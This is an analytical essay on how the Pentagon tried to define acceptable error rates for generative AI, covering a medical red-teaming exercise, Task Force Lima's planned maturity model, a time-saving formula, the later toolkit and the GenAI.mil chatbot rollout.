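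Of the three exercises, this one came closest to what Martell had asked for. It had two definite use cases, and its testers knew enough medicine to spot a bad answer. The organisers asked the testers to simulate real situations. If they behaved much as they would at work, dividing the confirmed errors by the number of answers would give a rough error rate. However, the announcement includes neither the number of answers nor the number of findings that were confirmed as errors. Eight hundred errors in 2,000 answers would rule out almost any medical use, but 800 in 200,000, or 0.4%, might be tolerable in a summary that a doctor checks against the notes.

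The Pentagon said the exercise would produce benchmark datasets for judging future products against "performance expectations". An expectation could be an acceptability condition, for example that no more than one summary in 1,000 omits a drug allergy, but the announcement doesn't state any expectations. By December 2026 there was no sign that the CDAO had published the datasets. It has a good reason to keep the questions secret, since developers could train on them, but it could still publish the expectations and scores. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged the CDAO to set up a benchmarking repository and standardise safety thresholds for buying AI.

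Seileen Mullen, then acting assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, said the findings would play "a crucial role" in shaping policy, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The CDAO told DefenseScoop it was writing a playbook so other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

### Public red-teaming as evidence

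Some critics object that AI red-teaming lacks method. Shortly after the 2023 contest, CyberScoop called it "essentially undefined and with few standards". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024) examined six exercises, including the one at DEF CON, and noted that industry teams do not disclose all of their methods. Practitioners accept part of the criticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues based on their work at Microsoft, includes the lesson that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking".

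Defenders of public testing usually argue that a crowd finds things a company's own testers miss. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told ITPro Today that public exercises capture a more diverse set of perspectives than a typical professional team. Her co-authors on the contest's report added that when laboratories test behind closed doors, a model's creators both define and carry out the tests. Google and Cohere, both represented among the report's authors, had models in the contest, so it was not entirely free of that problem. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) gives public participation another purpose, making people aware of how these systems might fail.

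The defence is convincing when the goal is to list failures. A grader at one of AI Village's trial events could not mark several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, and a small team of testers would have the same blind spots when writing questions. But a more varied crowd trying to break a model still does not show how often the model fails people who are not trying to break it. Finding failures also does not help in choosing between models once hackers can break all of them. Gray Swan reported that contestants in its later public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute had broken every model many times on every type of behaviour, so it compared the models by the share of attacks that succeeded. That share is useful for ranking models against determined attackers.

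### The feedback page and later exercises

Martell introduced Task Force Lima in his talk, as OODA Loop reported, and pointed hackers to the task force's feedback page on the Defense Digital Service's website. No copy of the page seems to be publicly available now, and there is no public evidence that any submission influenced policy. The task force may have received useful submissions that were never made public.

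The Pentagon does not appear to have held another public exercise of this kind in 2025 or 2026. Its research agency, DARPA, did run a contest at DEF CON, but it was about patching software vulnerabilities. Poulson's *When counterculture and empire merge* mentions that contest among the convention's military collaborations. Singapore's government repeated its public red-teaming challenge in 2026, according to IMDA (2026), the agency that published the results.

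The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that in August of that year the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing. A model that passes a security test, which might check for leaks of sensitive data, can still give a soldier the wrong instructions for his radio.

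## What the Pentagon did about acceptability criteria

The Pentagon had started work on acceptability conditions before Martell's DEF CON talk. On 7 August 2023, four days before the talk, he told CNN's Christiane Amanpour that the department had to lay out "a set of use cases … and acceptability conditions". CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), slides for contractors, quotes the remark to explain why the task force exists. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks chartered the task force on 10 August. Its commander, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, had by then spent two months setting it up, as he recalled in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event.

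Hicks's memo founding the task force, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets five aims, such as accelerating promising projects and building a culture of responsible use. It doesn't mention acceptability conditions, though the attached charter may. By 30 November, CDAO slides listed "Acceptability Criteria", the task force's name for these conditions, among its tasks. The criteria were under the heading "Accelerate" rather than "Guide", which covered policies and evaluation metrics, so the task force apparently saw them as a way to get models into use.

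The same slides give the example of a fictional lieutenant colonel who has to update a war plan. An LLM summarises the documents for a first draft, and his planners closely scrutinise its output. The main risk is output that contradicts military doctrine, and the measures of success include the model's speed and doctrinal accuracy. The example covers much of what an acceptability condition needs, but it includes no maximum error rate or test.

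### Use cases and interim guidance

Lugo's team first asked the whole department how people wanted to use generative AI. It had 184 answers by the end of November 2023 and nearly 230 by the following March, from junior enlisted personnel up to Strategic Command. One was to help chaplains write sermons. Hicks told reporters that others were for debugging software and speeding up the analysis of battle damage. According to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, Hicks said most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, but could add value with oversight.

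Collecting use cases was a sensible first step, because a sermon and a battle damage assessment need different limits on errors. Streilein, the CDAO's technology chief, told a conference in March 2024 that the most promising use cases were in the back office, Breaking Defense reported. He also singled out intelligence analysts, because their job already involves double-checking unreliable information.

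Meanwhile people were using chatbots, and the task force drafted interim guidance within 30 days of its founding. The Pentagon kept the document internal, but a spokesperson summarised it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The guidance urged the department's organisations to document the risks of each use, decide which were acceptable and justify the decision, rather than ban the tools outright. Existing rules still applied, and nobody could enter classified or controlled information into a public chatbot. Users were accountable for what they did with a model's help, and the guidance advised them to verify all the model's output.

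Lugo said at the CSIS event that nobody could blame Google or OpenAI for a bad report, and that commanders would answer for decisions they based on one. This accountability gives people a reason to check a model's output, but it doesn't make checking easier. It suits a staff officer who signs a report on a subject he knows, but a soldier who follows wrong instructions for an unfamiliar radio would be accountable for damage he could not have foreseen.

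The task force could not issue policy itself, and each service was free to be stricter than the Pentagon. The Space Force temporarily stopped its members from using web-based chatbots, citing data security. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* followed in June 2024.

### The logistics trial

In March 2024 the CDAO compared military planners who had a generative AI tool with others who didn't. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the office's quarterly experiments, described the trial at the CSIS event. Participants from several combatant commands had to recommend, in a very short time, how to move supplies. The tool showed its sources so that users could check for hallucinations. Strohmeyer called the test single-blind. The participants must have known whether they had the tool, so perhaps the people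 judging their plans didn't know who had used it.

The experiment ended the same week as the congressional hearing where Martell and Gaetz disagreed about whether LLMs let novices do experts' work. Settling their disagreement would take this kind of comparison, although the participants here were working military staff, not novices.

Asked about the results, Strohmeyer said that generative AI was neither a panacea nor a "Pandora's box of evil", but that it was proving valuable for some uses, such as spotting changes to a road network in open-source information or drafting a report for a person to edit. He gave no scores, and his examples did not come from the logistics task. The CDAO would need to know how many plans in each group contained a serious error, such as a route over a bridge too weak for the trucks, to set an acceptability condition from such a trial. If planners without the tool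 made such errors in 4% of their plans, the CDAO would at least have a reason to set a 4% limit for planners with it.

### The planned maturity model

The task force worked on a maturity model, a scale that rates how far people can rely on a system without checking it. It was inspired by the scale for self-driving cars, which runs from zero, where a person does all the driving, to five, where the car needs no human help anywhere. Lugo told DefenseScoop that a car may be able to drive itself on one kind of road but not on another. "In our case the road conditions will be our acceptability criteria," he said, and a model's maturity would be its ability to meet them. A model might, for example, meet the criteria for summarising a document but not those for advising on an unfamiliar weapon.

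The analogy is imperfect because a driver can see fog, but a user often can't tell which questions the model handles badly.

When the CDAO invited ideas from industry in late 2023, it asked for a maturity model that "should specify acceptability criteria" for different levels of capability, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOD CDAO Open Call for Large Language Model Maturity Model Ideas*. The office received more than 35 proposals and devoted a full day of its February 2024 symposium to them. In *Maturity Model Opening Remarks*, Streilein (2024) proposed listing the capabilities that a use case requires, deciding how much success depends on each, and then assessing a language model against those needs. He added in his slides that confidence must rest on objective metrics, and that firing munitions requires far more confidence than planning does. Two of the slides are titled "Workflow Acceptability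 Criteria".

Gray (2024), in *LLM Maturity Model for AI Risk Management in the DOD*, written for the engineering contractor Parsons, proposed a scale of this kind that rates each characteristic of a model, such as truthfulness, separately. "Basic" was the minimum acceptable rating. "Developing" meant slightly below or near average human performance, and "Mature" meant near or above the best human performance. Gray considered only a mature model suitable for unsupervised use.

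This usefully sets an actual bar, but it measures models against people rather than against the consequences of an error. If the best technicians are right 99% of the time, a model could match them, count as mature and work unsupervised while making a thousand times as many errors as Martell's five nines (99.999%) allow.

Breaking Defense reported that Martell told Congress in March 2024 that companies had claimed level five, but "objectively speaking, we're really at level three", with a few at level four. That was generous if he meant the levels literally, because a level-three car drives itself under certain conditions and alerts the driver to take over when they no longer hold, whereas a hallucinating model gives no warning. Streilein had told a conference the day before that an LLM's answers "always have to be verified", which is closer to level two, where the driver supervises the car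 throughout. The Pentagon planned its own five-level scale, so Martell may have meant something else by level three. Either way, a single rating for the whole field conflicts with Lugo's analogy, in which the level depends on the road.

Streilein also said the scale would not be "a bar" forbidding the use of models below some level, according to GovConWire's *CDAO’s William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model* (2024). It would tell people how to adapt their work to a model, such as by having a human verify its output. This is weaker than an acceptability condition, which does set a bar. The scale and the condition are compatible if the condition applies to the model and the human checker together, but then someone has to measure how many errors the checker misses.

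### When a model saves time

The most exact answer to "how good is good enough?" in the symposium slides was about time, not safety. In the same deck as Streilein's remarks, Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute assumed that a user checks each answer and asks again until one is acceptable. If a share p of answers is acceptable, this takes 1/p attempts on average. If each attempt takes the model time M to answer and the user time V to check, the average total is (M + V)/p. Using the model therefore saves time on average only if p is greater than (M + V)/H, where H is the time the task takes by hand. Johnson's estimates for three tasks give very different thresholds.

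| Task | By hand | Model's answer | Checking | Share of acceptable answers needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short script | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | More than 11% |
| Summarising ten pages | 45 minutes | 20 seconds | 30 minutes | More than 67% |
| Extracting details from case notes | 34 seconds | 3 seconds | 34 seconds | Cannot save time |

This supports Martell's view that how easily people can check a model's output matters as much as its accuracy. A model that writes a usable script one time in five is worth having because scripts are easy to check, but even a perfectly accurate model doesn't help with the case notes if a person has to check everything.

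Johnson also concluded that less skilled people should gain more, because novices take so long without help. Martell expected experts to gain most. They disagree because Johnson's calculation assumes that the user recognises every bad answer. A novice who accepts a wrong answer finishes quickly, and the formula counts this as a success. Johnson acknowledged that factors other than time mattered, including the quality of the response and the mental effort.

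Another part of the deck explains why the CDAO found it hard to set a limit on errors. The office had tried an automatic measure called SelfCheckGPT, which puts the same question to a model repeatedly and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination. One version's results had a minimal relationship with subject experts' accuracy ratings, and another's had none. Consistency is an imperfect guide to truth because a model that has firmly learned something false will repeat it every time. Without an automatic measure that agrees with experts, the experts have to grade the answers themselves, and demonstrating 99.999% accuracy takes about 300,000 answers.

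### What became of the maturity model

Streilein promised version 1.0 by the end of June 2024. It was to include the five-level scale, datasets for comparing models, and a process for fitting a model of a given level into people's work. Inside Defense also reported that Lugo said an initial version would be out for comment "within the next month".

There is no sign that the CDAO ever published the LLM maturity model. DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* (October 2024) reported that Pentagon spokespeople had not directly answered questions about the task force's required deliverables and had not granted an interview with Lugo since August. The list of publications on the CDAO's *Resources* page, which runs to January 2025, includes a lexicon and several one-page fact sheets but no maturity model. The office may have circulated a draft internally.

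Martell's departure in April 2024 may be part of the explanation. His successor, Radha Plumb, put more weight on experimentation. In July she said that the task force's advice would help the office choose use cases for its "experimentation journey" and understand what guardrails it needed, according to Defense One (2024).

### A toolkit in place of criteria

Plumb closed the task force in December 2024. The public summary of its final report, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, recommended that the department keep piloting generative AI rapidly and remove obstacles to expanding the best pilots. It listed hallucination and "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's limitations. It said leaders should deploy generative AI only "in situations for which it is well suited", which the acceptability criteria were meant to identify, but it mentioned neither the criteria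 nor the maturity model. The full report may have said more.

The work passed to a new group, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, with about $100 million for its first efforts. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reports that $35 million of this was for four pilots, to run in 90-day increments. The task force had sorted its use cases into 15 areas, which CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page lists, from procurement and human resources to logistics and uncrewed systems. These areas are useful for organising a budget but too broad for an acceptability condition. Logistics, for example, includes both drafting a memo about spare parts and deciding how much fuel a convoy needs.

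The CDAO released a generative AI toolkit on the day Plumb announced the cell. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit guides project leaders through each stage of development and expands an earlier, general version with 33 tools for the risks of generative AI. A screening guide helps them decide whether they need generative AI. The CDAO said the toolkit supports "a federated approach to GenAI development and governance", which suggests that individual projects were to set their own reliability targets.

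Plumb similarly told reporters that the department must have its own reliability standards, and that a project would test a technology repeatedly until it reached "the reliability level that will allow us to deploy it". That level would "vary use case by use case". Martell had said much the same, with examples ranging from a first draft to a battlefield decision. The people who run a radio unit know better than officials in Washington how a damaged radio affects their work. If the CDAO had set nearly 230 limits itself, it would have got many of them wrong.

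But a project leader who sets his own target can choose one that the tool already meets. He probably also knows less about testing than the CDAO, which had itself struggled to find a measure that agreed with experts. One of Martell's main purposes was to push industry to build the right thing, and Streilein had said that the maturity model would "help industry understand where the DOD needs the capability to be". Delegation gives up that purpose, because companies can't build towards hundreds of separate targets that they never see.

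The CDAO had good reason to let projects set their own numbers, but it could have standardised how they stated them. Each project could have been required to define an error, set a maximum error rate, say how many trials support the result and share all this with bidders. Embedding test teams in the pilots, as the summary recommended, would have helped projects measure errors, provided the teams had a limit to measure against.

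### Chatbots for two million users

In 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research and engineering chief to speed up what the CDAO's timeline calls "department-wide AI transformation". That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website offering chatbots to all its military, civilian and contract staff. Google's Gemini came first. On 31 August 2026, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the other two had been added. Hale (2026) reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that the site had 1.5 million users by June. By September, more than two million people were using it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

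At that scale, even a small error rate produces many errors. If two million people each ask ten questions a week and one answer in 1,000 is wrong, they receive 20,000 wrong answers a week. At five nines, they would receive 200. Most of these errors would do little harm, since much of the work is presumably drafting. Drafting a report to Congress, one of the uses in Hale's article, is close to Martell's example of a low-risk use, as long as the official who sends the report knows the subject and reads it first.

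Models demonstrably have to pass a security test before they join GenAI.mil. When the site opened, all of its tools were certified for controlled unclassified information and for Impact Level 5, a cloud data protection standard, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The ChatGPT testing that Tucker reported was also for security. Such certification determines what data people may enter but doesn't limit how often the answers may be wrong. The CDAO's public approach to reliability is still the toolkit, which it continued to offer on its Rapid Capabilities Cell page after the department took the name Department of War. Individual projects may have set strict limits of their own without publishing them.

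The launch announcements said that grounding Gemini's answers in Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk" of hallucination. An acceptability condition would give the rate of errors that remains. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), a set of official slides from August, warned that hallucination is more likely when the site relies only on public web data, and that the AI can summarise a military standard but "knows nothing about the real-world implications". The slides recommend connecting the site to the department's own data. Both statements could be true, since web searches may reduce errors and official records may reduce them further.

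Officers had urged caution from the start. Lugo encouraged users to experiment but wanted them to be sceptical and keep a human involved. In September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer stressed the danger of falling behind. According to Graham, he rejected calls to slow AI development, saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That is an argument against stopping development, and a much weaker one against testing a model before soldiers rely on it for a particular task.

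The task force's executive summary contains a better argument for speed. If the department offers no approved chatbot, its staff will ask commercial ones, where they may leak sensitive information and would still get hallucinations. This justifies opening a general chatbot quickly, with a warning to check its answers, but not using it for equipment instructions that the reader cannot check.

The department's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026, called for deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Strict testing could barely meet that schedule. At one minute per answer, about 30 people working full time could mark 300,000 answers in 30 days. They would have to start again with every new model and use a separate set of questions for each use that demanded five nines, so this would be practical only for the few tasks where a wrong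 answer might kill someone.
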